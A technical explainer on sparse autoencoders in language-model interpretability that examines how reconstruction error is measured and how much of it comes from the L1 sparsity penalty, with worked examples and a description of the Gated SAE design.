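# Sparsity penalties, activation functions and the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders

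## What does a sparse autoencoder leave unexplained, and how is that measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because many of the directions match something a person can name, such as a language, a topic or a point of grammar. The sum always leaves out some of the internal state. How much it leaves out depends on how the SAE was trained, how many directions its designers allowed, and what the internal states are like. Measuring the total left out is less simple than it looks, and it is harder to tell how much of it is due to each cause.

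### Activations, superposition and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called the activation, with 768 entries in the small GPT-2 and several thousand in larger models. Reading this vector one entry at a time mostly fails, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other. If the model has more features than that, some of their directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This works when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are nonzero on any one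 input, because overlapping features are then seldom active together.

The smallest case has two features stored in a single number, one pushing it up and the other pushing it down. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that first sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer. A nonlinear step is therefore essential to recovering the features.

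If superposition is the right picture, an activation $x$ is roughly a constant plus a sparse weighted sum of feature directions. An SAE looks for the directions and the weights together, using nothing but a large pile of activations. It has two parts:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder subtracts a bias from the activation and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row for each entry of the code $z$, which gives one pre-activation per entry. The activation function $\sigma$ turns most of these pre-activations into zeros, and the result is $z$. The entries of $z$ are called latents, and the latents that are nonzero on a given input form its support. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its decoder direction, and sums the results to give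 the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns make up the dictionary, and their number is the SAE's width, which is usually several times the dimension of the activation and sometimes thousands of times.

In the original recipe $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values times a coefficient $\lambda$. Designers would prefer to penalise the number of nonzero latents, but that number does not respond to small changes in the weights, so it has no usable gradient. They use the L1 penalty instead because it has one, but it also reduces the values of latents that should be active, an effect known as shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains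 that training must also keep the decoder columns at unit length, because halving every latent and doubling every column would otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Later designs keep this basic structure but change $\sigma$, the sparsity term, or both. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations, sets the rest to zero, and uses no sparsity penalty.

### Error in the activation

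The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of nonzero latents per input. The leftover is the residual, $x - \hat{x}$, also known as the SAE error or, more colourfully, as dark matter. Its mean squared length is the mean squared error (MSE), but an MSE depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers. Dividing by the variance gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

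$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 1, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would score 0. "Variance explained" is one minus this score.

FVU adds up squared error over all directions, so a direction along which activations vary a great deal dominates the score. This matters more than one might guess. In many language models a few entries take enormous values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these outliers put between 70% and 99.9% of the middle-layer variance along a single direction. Call that direction's share $w_1$. If the SAE reproduces the direction almost exactly, as theirs did, then the error on everything else, which they call content, is

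$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The total-variance figure understated the content error by a factor of about 890.

The ratio of content FVU to total FVU varies widely among published SAEs. Delisle and Tan report a median ratio of 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, Google's current open collection, nearly 99 for Qwen Scope on unfiltered activations, and 1.02 to 1.05 for three older collections. Much of the spread comes from preprocessing. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 centre each activation and rescale it to a fixed length before encoding. For the same dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 after that rescaling and 10.9 in the original space. Comparing FVU figures from different groups therefore means little unless both groups treated the activations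 the same way.

### Error in the model's behaviour

The second family of measures ignores the geometry and asks what happens to the language model. One runs the model, swaps the activation for its reconstruction partway through, and records how much worse the next-token predictions become. The common summary is loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(0) - \text{CE}(x)}$$

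where CE is the model's average cross-entropy loss with the reconstruction, the true activation or a vector of zeros in place. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that returns only zeros scores 0%.

How much an SAE seems to leave unexplained depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and its loss recovered was 98.2%. They also estimated that a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. The same SAE therefore seems nearly complete by the first measure, while by the second its effect on loss is equivalent to removing 90% of the pretraining compute.

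The two figures are consistent because zeroing the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, damages the model so badly that the score's denominator becomes very large. If zeroing added 10 units of loss, for example, a score of 98.2% would still leave 0.18 units of damage. Language-model loss falls slowly with compute, so recovering even 0.18 units takes much more training. Gao and colleagues preferred the compute figure for this reason. It does seem the less misleading of the two, but it requires a series of comparable models trained at different scales, which few people outside the large laboratories have. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zeros, which shrinks the denominator and lowers the score. Shi and colleagues point out that scores from the two baselines need to be interpreted separately.

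The two families of measures agree quite well within one SAE design, but the relation between them shifts across designs. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between MSE and the damage to the model's predictions when they varied only the width. At the same L0 and MSE, however, their TopK SAEs damaged the predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions. This is because squared error weights all variance equally, even though some of it has little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an SAE trained for reconstruction had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the output and later activations had two latents for that direction.

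MSE and L0 together cannot determine how much the reconstruction error affects a later layer. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this by constructing two codes for the same pair of two-dimensional inputs. Both codes use one nonzero latent per input and have exactly equal squared error, but one reconstruction is more faithful along one direction and the other along a different one. The effect of the error on a later layer therefore depends on which direction that layer reads.

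Shi and colleagues found that researchers use "dark matter" for three different quantities: the unexplained share of activation variance, the share of influence that passes through error terms when researchers trace a computation, and the share of prompts for which the tracing gave no satisfying account. These shares have different denominators, and one cannot convert between them. Below, "residual" means the vector $x - \hat{x}$.

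### The reconstruction–sparsity frontier

A single trained SAE gives one point, its reconstruction error at its L0. To judge a design, researchers train it at several sparsity settings and join the points. The resulting curve is the reconstruction–sparsity frontier, the lowest error the design reaches at each L0. For a ReLU SAE the setting is $\lambda$, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept to draw their curves. For a TopK SAE it is $k$. The practice has hardly changed since. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) plots variance explained and the change in language-model loss against L0, with one curve per dictionary size. Because a penalty coefficient does not fix L0 exactly, the points for two designs rarely line up, and Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between them to compare designs at an L0 of 128.

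The comparison has to hold L0 and width fixed because raising either one lowers the error without any improvement in the design. More active latents mean more numbers to describe each activation, and as L0 approaches the dimension of the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial. A wider dictionary offers more directions to choose from, so each choice carries more information. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised MSE of their GPT-4 SAEs that shows the size of both effects. It gives an error of about 0.42 for a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 32 active, about 0.34 for the same dictionary with 128 active, and about 0.30 for a dictionary of 16.8 million with 32 active. A new activation function tested at four times the L0 of an old one would therefore look much better even if the function itself were no improvement.

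Comparisons between SAEs don't all hold the same things fixed. The Gated SAE proposed by Rajamanoharan and colleagues needs up to 1.5 times the compute per training step, so they gave the ordinary SAE 50% more latents to compensate. If the Gated SAE does better than a wider ordinary SAE, it would presumably also do better than one of equal width. If it does worse, the result is harder to interpret, because the ordinary SAE's extra latents could be the reason.

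The sparsity-reconstruction frontier measures only how much of the activation is left unexplained at a given sparsity, so an SAE with a better frontier is not necessarily a better SAE. Gao and colleagues give the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input, which could place a direction at every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly while revealing nothing about the model. Less extreme cases occur in practice. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics for *SAEBench* (2025). According to the findings published with Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* release, the Matryoshka design, in which nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation alone, came first on five of the eight metrics despite a slightly worse frontier.

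### Where the residual comes from

If an activation consists of three orthogonal features plus a little noise, $3a + 2b + c + \varepsilon$, an SAE's reconstruction can differ from it in five ways.

1. It activates the right three latents but gives them the values 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The support is correct, the magnitudes are not, and the squared error is 0.75 plus the noise. Shrinkage looks like this.
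2. It activates a latent whose direction merely overlaps with $b$ and leaves the latent for $b$ at zero, although both are in the dictionary.
3. The dictionary has no direction for $c$, perhaps because $c$ is rare and the available latents went to commoner features.
4. The dictionary has all three directions but the SAE may use only two latents, so the best it can do is drop $c$.
5. The noise $\varepsilon$ follows no direction that recurs from one input to the next, and no sparse sum of reusable directions will reproduce it.

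Cases 3 and 4 leave exactly the same residual, $c + \varepsilon$, so the residual alone cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires changing the autoencoder's width or L0 and seeing whether the error goes away.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, put the same idea into a formula. Suppose the activation is a sparse sum of true feature directions $y_i$ with weights $w_i$, plus a dense part that no small set of directions can hold, and suppose the SAE has learned imperfect versions $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{w}_i$ of the $m$ most common features. Then

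$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} w_i y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{neither}}$$

The formula is a model of activations rather than a measurement, because nobody has a list of the true features of a trained language model. It also makes fewer distinctions than the list above. Its first sum combines the errors from wrong magnitudes, wrong latents and a tight L0 limit. The L0 limit contributes to this sum because a feature that the SAE has learned but can't use within the limit gets a weight of zero.

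Sorting the error by its remedy is more useful for deciding what could be fixed. A *training artifact* is error that a different objective, activation function or encoder would remove at the same width and L0. It includes wrong magnitudes and wrong latents, both of which have fairly direct tests. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the support and recomputed only the values of the active latents, which isolates errors of magnitude. Engels and colleagues froze the decoder and searched for a better sparse code, which also catches many errors of selection. *Budget error* covers the missing directions and the dropped ones, and disappears only if the SAE gets more latents or a higher L0. The rest is a *property of the activations*, meaning structure that is not a sparse sum of directions, whether noise or something more interesting. The main evidence for this remainder is that error seems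 to level off above zero as SAEs grow wider, though a plateau within the tested range does not prove a permanent floor.

These classes are meaningful only at realistic dictionary widths and with a stated rule for counting latents. TopK gives every token the same number of latents, which Gao and colleagues considered probably suboptimal, since some tokens need more than others. If the rule is "at most 32 latents on this token", the error on a complicated token is budget error. If the rule is "32 on average", a design that shifted latents from easy tokens to hard ones could remove some of that error without raising the average, so the same error counts as an artifact. If an infinite dictionary is allowed, even pure noise counts as budget error.

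Reconstruction error that seems to come from the activations themselves, or from too small a budget, can sometimes be reduced by changing the training. In their work on massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that ordinary TopK SAEs reconstructed tokens with extreme values poorly, apart from one dominant direction. In the three models where they counted, the SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions at least partly aligned with it. They then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output afterwards. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where the cause did lie in the activations, this reduced the content error by 33.9%, and 99.4% of that gain remained when they counted the separately stored direction against the budget of 64. In the other models they tested, the improvement was much smaller, between 0.8% and 4.9%.

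## How much error does the L1 penalty itself cause?

Simple algebra gives the exact amount by which an L1 penalty shrinks a single latent's activation. It is harder to determine how much of a trained SAE's error comes from this shrinkage, because the penalty also affects which latents fire and which directions the decoder learns, and errors from all three sources end up in the same residual.

### Shrinkage in a single latent

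Suppose an activation is $a\,d$, where $d$ is a direction of length one and $a$ is positive, and suppose the dictionary contains $d$ exactly. If the latent for $d$ has the value $f$, the reconstruction is $f\,d$ and the loss is

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The derivative with respect to $f$ is $-2(a-f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. When $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$ this value is negative, and a ReLU cannot output a negative number, so the best available value is zero. Altogether,

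$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give an example with a true value of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, where the latent is 1/2 even though a perfect reconstruction is possible.

Lowering $f$ from $a$ by a small amount $\delta$ adds only $\delta^2$ to the squared error but cuts the penalty by $\lambda\delta$, so some shrinkage always lowers the total loss. More data or longer training won't remove the shrinkage, because the shrunken value minimises the loss.

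The formula subtracts the same amount from every active latent. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 10 loses 5% of its value, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature weaker than 0.5 is set to zero. In this simple case, how often a feature occurs doesn't matter, because an absent feature adds nothing to either term of the loss. The scale of the activations does matter, because subtracting a fixed $\lambda/2$ removes a larger share of small activations than of large ones. The training recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) therefore rescales each dataset to give the activations an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is their dimension, so that one value of $\lambda$ has about the same effect in models of different sizes.

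With several orthogonal directions, the same calculation applies to each one separately. If an activation has magnitudes 3, 1 and 0.4 along three dictionary directions, and $\lambda = 1$ again, soft thresholding gives the code 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Its squared error is $0.25 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.66$ and its penalty is 3, for a total loss of 3.66. The exact code has no error, but its penalty of 4.4 makes its total loss higher, so training will produce the less accurate reconstruction.

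| Code | Values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| As trained with L1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.66 |
| All values multiplied by 1.23 | 3.08, 0.62, 0 | 0.31 |
| Active values refitted one by one | 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 |

The factor of 1.23 is the best single correction for this activation, and it removes about half of the error. It can't remove all of the shrinkage because multiplying does not undo a subtraction. The strong latent is now slightly too large, and the weak one is still much too small. Refitting the two values separately leaves only the 0.16 from the third direction. No code with two latents could do better, so that part is budget error, and the penalty causes the other three quarters of the original error.

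The orthogonal directions in this example favour L1. With them, soft thresholding always keeps the largest magnitudes, so the penalty picks the right latents and the only error is in their values. A real dictionary has far more directions than the activation has dimensions, so its directions must overlap, and the penalty is no longer guaranteed to pick the right latents.

### Decoder length and the norm-weighted penalty

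The derivation assumed that $d$ has length one. Without this constraint, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Capping the length at one works equally well, because the penalty makes the columns grow until they reach the cap.

Anthropic's recipe leaves the columns free and multiplies each latent by the length of its column inside the penalty:

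$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder column for latent $z_i$. Halving a latent and doubling its column now leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic considered this change to the penalty the most important it had made to its training since 2023. After training, dividing each column by its length and multiplying the matching encoder weights and bias by that length gives an SAE with unit columns and identical predictions.

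The weighted penalty shrinks latents just as much as the original. Each latent's contribution to the reconstruction has magnitude $g = z_i\|d_i\|_2$, and minimising $(a - g)^2 + \lambda g$ gives $g = a - \lambda/2$ as before. Anthropic listed shrinkage among the things still to improve. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe its later training setup, which gives each latent a learned threshold.

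### Measuring shrinkage from the reconstructions

In a trained language model nobody knows the true magnitude $a$, so one cannot simply compare it with the latent. One can, however, ask whether the reconstructions as a whole are too small. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their paper on Gated SAEs, define the relative reconstruction bias as

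$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\|_2^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}$$

Dividing all the reconstructions by $\gamma$ brings them as close to the inputs as uniform rescaling can. A value of 1 means that no uniform rescaling would help, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. In the example with three directions, the reconstruction has a squared length of 6.5 and a dot product of 8 with the input, so $\gamma = 6.5/8 \approx 0.81$, and the best rescaling multiplies the reconstruction by about 1.23.

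The first version of the paper had the wrong closed-form formula. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, pointed out in a public comment that for an input of 1 and a reconstruction of 1/2, the printed formula gave $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, when the answer should be 1/2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the mistake. The two formulas agree when there is no shrinkage and differ only slightly when there is little, and the corrected plots supported the same conclusions.

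It might seem simpler to compare the average length of the reconstructions with that of the inputs. The trouble is that even an SAE with no shrinkage produces reconstructions that are too short. If $\gamma = 1$, then $\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]$, and expanding the squared error gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

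This is Pythagoras' theorem, averaged over inputs. The reconstruction and the residual are at right angles on average, so the reconstruction's average squared length is the input's minus the residual's. In the example, the refitted code has a squared length of 10, against 10.16 for the input, and the difference is its error of 0.16. If the residual holds 20% of the input's squared length, an unbiased reconstruction will have about 89% of the input's length even without shrinkage. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, gave this as the reason for using $\gamma$ and expected a plain ratio of norms to be below 1 even for Gated SAEs.

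Rajamanoharan and colleagues found clear shrinkage in SAEs trained with L1 on Gemma-7B. For the attention output at layer 20, $\gamma$ rose from 0.72 at an L0 of 11 to 0.90 at an L0 of 330, as expected if a stronger penalty subtracts more. Gated SAEs, which apply the penalty only to the selection of latents, stayed between 0.99 and 1.04 at the same site. Shrinkage of this kind was slight in the residual stream of Pythia-2.8B, where the L1-trained SAEs had $\gamma$ between 0.92 and 1.02.

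These figures put a limit on the error that uniform shrinkage can explain. Dividing the reconstructions by $\gamma$ lowers the mean squared error by $(1/\gamma - 1)^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2$. The rescaled reconstructions are unbiased, so by the norm identity their mean squared length cannot exceed that of the inputs. It follows that the saving is at most

$$(1-\gamma)^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2$$

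The best uniform correction removes error equal to about 8% of the inputs' mean squared length when $\gamma$ is 0.72, 1% when it is 0.90, and always below 1% for the Pythia residual stream. If an SAE leaves a fifth of the squared length unexplained, most of that fifth would therefore remain after the correction.

The limit applies only to a correction that is the same for every latent. The middle row of the table above has $\gamma = 1$, yet nearly half of its remaining error comes from wrong magnitudes. A few very strong latents can also dominate $\gamma$, just as high-variance directions dominate FVU. Subtracting $\lambda/2$ from a huge latent makes almost no difference, so in a layer with the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, $\gamma$ could be close to 1 while the weaker latents lose much of their magnitude. This may partly explain why the residual-stream figures look so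 good, but we can't tell from the published averages.

### What happens when the magnitudes are corrected

A finer test is to correct each latent individually and measure how much of the error this removes. The simplest version takes a trained SAE, freezes the encoder so that the same latents fire as before, and trains a scale factor for each latent without the sparsity penalty.

This fine-tuning lowered the mean squared error by 6% on average for SAEs with 2,048 latents trained on the six layers of Pythia-70M, a much smaller model from the same family. It also removed 16% of the increase in perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) caused by splicing the SAEs into the model. Fine-tuning the decoder as well raised these reductions to 9% and 24%. Continuing the original training on the same amount of text gave reductions of only 0.2% and 0.5%, so the gains did not come from the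 extra training.

Before the correction, the reconstructions had between 84% and 89% of the inputs' length in five of the six layers. Fine-tuning the scale factors and the decoder raised this to between 92% and 98%. By the norm identity, an unbiased reconstruction should still be shorter than its input if it misses any part of it, so the remaining shortfall is not necessarily shrinkage.

A reduction of 6% is much smaller than the three quarters in the worked example. One reason is that the example assumed a perfect dictionary, while an SAE with only four times as many latents as dimensions probably lacks many directions. Another is that a single scale factor can't correct a latent whose value varies. If the true value is sometimes 1 and sometimes 3, and $\lambda = 1$, the latent's value is 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Correcting the first takes a factor of 2, and correcting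 the second takes a factor of only 1.2.

The changes in individual latents give the formula mixed support. In layer 5, the amount that fine-tuning added to a latent was almost uncorrelated with the logarithm of its strength (−0.08), which fits a constant subtraction. But the amount had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of how often the latent fired, which the formula does not include. With frequency held fixed, the correlation with strength rose to 0.38. The single-latent model evidently omits something that matters in a real dictionary, and the obvious candidate is the overlap between directions.

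Gao and colleagues' refitting test makes a more generous correction. It keeps the decoder and support fixed and finds the best non-negative values for each input separately, which removes all the magnitude error that can be removed with that support. In ReLU SAEs trained with L1, the refitted values were larger on average than the originals, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on magnitude, the changes were smaller and the refitted values were not systematically larger.

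Refitting noticeably improved the reconstruction and the language model's predictions for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, so some errors of magnitude must have another cause, presumably that one linear map and a threshold cannot compute the best values for overlapping directions. The improvement that Gao and colleagues measured in ReLU SAEs is therefore an upper limit on the error that shrinkage causes for a given support and dictionary. That improvement closed only part of the gap between the ReLU and TopK SAEs, so this shrinkage cannot fully explain why L1 does worse than TopK.

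Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a correction that includes a shift, which can restore a constant that the penalty has subtracted. A scale factor alone can't do this. They froze an SAE trained with L1 and learned a rescaling and a shift for each latent's pre-activation, applied only when the original SAE would have activated that latent. On a single-layer language model, the correction eliminated shrinkage as measured by $\gamma$. At each L0, however, it improved loss recovered only a little, leaving a large gap to Gated SAEs of the same width. Since the corrected SAE had the same encoder and decoder directions as the original, they attributed most of the Gated SAE's advantage to better directions.

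I put some weight on the agreement between these experiments because they differ in model, method and measure of error. But none of them gives a figure for L1-trained SAEs in general. The one clear percentage comes from a very small model, and the rescale-and-shift test used a one-layer model.

### Damage to the choice of latents

If wrong magnitudes explain only a modest part of the gap, the L1 penalty must also cause error in other ways. One is by changing which latents are active. L1 penalizes the total magnitude of the latents, whereas L0 counts the active ones, so a code with a lower L1 penalty can have more active latents.

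An activation might be exactly the sum of two unit directions that point largely away from each other, with a cosine of −0.8. The activation has a length of only 0.63, but each latent must be 1 to reconstruct it, so their total magnitude is 2. If the dictionary also holds three orthogonal directions that make up the same activation in equal parts, their latents are about 0.37 each and add up to 1.10. Both codes reconstruct the activation perfectly. For small $\lambda$, the code with three latents has the lower loss, though the code with two is sparser by the measure researchers report, the number of active latents.

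A more common problem is that L1 barely penalizes very weak latents. Soft thresholding is continuous, so a latent whose pre-activation is just above zero takes a value such as 0.01. Its L1 penalty is a hundredth of the penalty on a latent of 1, but both add one to L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that SAEs trained with L1 tend to have many such latents, which raise L0 while adding little to the reconstruction. They thought it plausible that pruning these latents after training would close some of the gap between L1-trained SAEs and Gated SAEs.

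Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty, then applying a cutoff to keep only the strongest latents, sometimes worked better than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0 directly. This is presumably because the weak penalty distorts the magnitudes and directions less. If the penalty were only an imperfect way of counting latents, we would expect training at the final sparsity to work better, because the SAE could adapt to it.

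A strong penalty might also do lasting damage early in training. A ReLU latent that is zero on every input receives no gradient, so it cannot recover by itself. In a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team blamed the L1 penalty for killing latents before they learned a useful direction and called this a constant struggle. In Anthropic's 2024 recipe, $\lambda$ rises gradually from 0 over the first 5% of training, which should give latents time to become useful before the penalty reaches full strength.

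Weaker L1 penalties sometimes go with more dead latents. In the runs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tabulate for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, every L1-trained SAE with $\lambda$ of $4\times10^{-5}$ or more kept at least 88% of its latents alive, while those with $\lambda$ of $3\times10^{-5}$ or less kept at most 36%. The paper reports few patterns as to which runs had problems with dead latents. The number of dead latents in an L1-trained SAE is therefore a poor guide to how much the penalty has harmed it.

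### Damage to the directions

The penalty can also distort the dictionary, even when the number of active latents stays the same. Suppose two features are at right angles and both have magnitude 1 on some input. With the true directions in the decoder, the latents are 1 and 1, and their total is 2. If the two columns tilt towards each other until the angle between them is 60 degrees, latents of 0.82 each produce the same vector, and the total falls to 1.63. The tilt adds reconstruction error only on inputs where one of the features appears alone, when it leaves about 7% of that feature's squared length unexplained. The penalty therefore favours the tilted columns more when the two features occur together more often. Correcting the latents' values does not remove the tilt.

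To see whether trained dictionaries differ in quality, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders with a search algorithm called gradient pursuit. Given a fixed dictionary and a target number of latents, the algorithm picks directions one at a time, readjusting their weights as it goes. Every dictionary gets the same search, so differences in the results come only from the directions.

Dictionaries from Gated SAEs did slightly better than those from L1-trained SAEs at most target sparsities. The difference was larger among the L1-trained SAEs, where dictionaries trained to an L0 of around 100 beat those trained to an L0 of around 10 at almost every target L0, including 10. The best L1-trained dictionary (training L0 of about 99) was comparable to the best Gated dictionary (training L0 of about 20).

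A strong L1 penalty seems to produce worse directions, and a weaker penalty largely avoids the problem. The best Gated SAE dictionaries came from much sparser training, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that any SAE with few active latents learns poorly because each latent gets fewer training examples. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also raise the possibility that weakly active latents inflate the L0 figures for L1-trained SAEs. An SAE with a nominal L0 of 100 may effectively use far fewer latents, in which case the contrast between the two designs is smaller than it looks.

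Comparing L1-trained and Gated SAEs at equal sparsity gives some idea of the total error the L1 penalty causes. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an L1-trained SAE with an L0 of 27.8 added 0.49 to the language model's cross-entropy loss, while a Gated SAE with an L0 of 28.0 added 0.25, despite having a third fewer latents. The L1-trained SAE had a $\gamma$ of 0.88, so uniform rescaling could have recovered at most 1.5% of the activations' mean squared length. Squared length and cross-entropy loss are in different units, but it would be surprising if so small a correction accounted for half of the added loss. A replication in the Transformer Circuits Thread also found that Gated and TopK SAEs reconstructed activations significantly better than L1-trained SAEs at a given L0.

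Half is a rough estimate for one layer of one model, and it may understate the error L1 causes. The Gated SAE still uses an L1 penalty to train the part of the encoder that selects latents, so the comparison leaves out any error the penalty causes there.

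## How can an autoencoder select latents without shrinking them?

An SAE's encoder selects which latents are active for a given input and estimates how large each of them should be. A ReLU encoder uses each latent's pre-activation for both, so any pressure that turns more latents off also lowers the values of those that stay on. The L1 penalty therefore helps with selection but biases the estimated values downward.

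Even without a sparsity penalty, deciding whether a feature is on conflicts with estimating its strength when the encoder uses a ReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical feature that is on for half of the inputs. The encoder measures it by projecting the activation onto a fixed direction. When the feature is on, the projection averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is off, interference from overlapping features scatters the projection around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU with its cutoff at 0 gives the right value when the feature is on, but it also fires on half of the inputs where the feature is off. Moving the cutoff to 1 reduces that share to 16%. But a ReLU outputs the distance above its cutoff, so a projection of 2 now gives a latent of 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but also doubles the differences between values,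 so projections of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 become 1, 2 and 3.

An autoencoder can select latents without shrinking them by using a function that sets inputs below a threshold, such as 1, to 0 and leaves larger inputs unchanged. Two designs from 2024 do this. The Gated SAE uses separate parameters to decide which latents are active and to estimate their values, while the JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold in its activation function.

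### The Gated SAE

A Gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent and combines them:

$$\pi^{\text{gate}} = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \pi^{\text{mag}} = W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}$$

$$z_i = \mathbb{1}\left[\pi^{\text{gate}}_i > 0\right]\cdot \text{ReLU}\left(\pi^{\text{mag}}_i\right)$$

The gate path switches latent $i$ on or off, and the magnitude path supplies its value. Two full encoder matrices would give the SAE 50% more parameters, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues made each row of $W_{\text{mag}}$ the matching row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned positive factor, $e^{r_i}$. Both paths therefore project the activation onto the same direction and differ only in scale and bias, so the second path adds two parameters per latent.

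The obvious way to train this network is to add up the reconstruction error and an L1 penalty on the gate's output. That fails because the output is always 0 or 1. A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so no gradient passes through it to the gate. The actual loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}})\|_1 \;+\; \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}\left(\text{ReLU}(\pi^{\text{gate}})\right)\|_2^2$$

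The reconstruction error trains the decoder and the magnitude path, with no penalty on size. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, which do have a gradient. This penalty alone would close every gate, because training could lower the gate's bias until nothing fired, and the reconstruction error has no influence on that bias. The auxiliary reconstruction at the end of the formula prevents this. It passes the gate's positive pre-activations through the decoder as if they were latents and adds the resulting error to the loss, so a gate has to open when its direction is needed for the reconstruction.

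The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradients train the gate but not the decoder. An L1 penalty shrinks the gate's pre-activations, just as it shrinks the latents of an ordinary SAE. If the decoder also had to reconstruct activations from these shrunken values, it would learn directions that suit them. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary term update the decoder, the frontier got worse on a one-layer language model. This fits the evidence that the penalty harms directions as well as magnitudes.

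Freezing does not seem necessary, though. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained a variant on Gemma 2 9B with an unfrozen decoder and a penalty weighted by the length of each decoder column. The variant had a similar frontier to the original and was trained without resampling, the periodic re-initialisation of dead latents. The original loss left about 40% of latents dead at layer 20 even with resampling.

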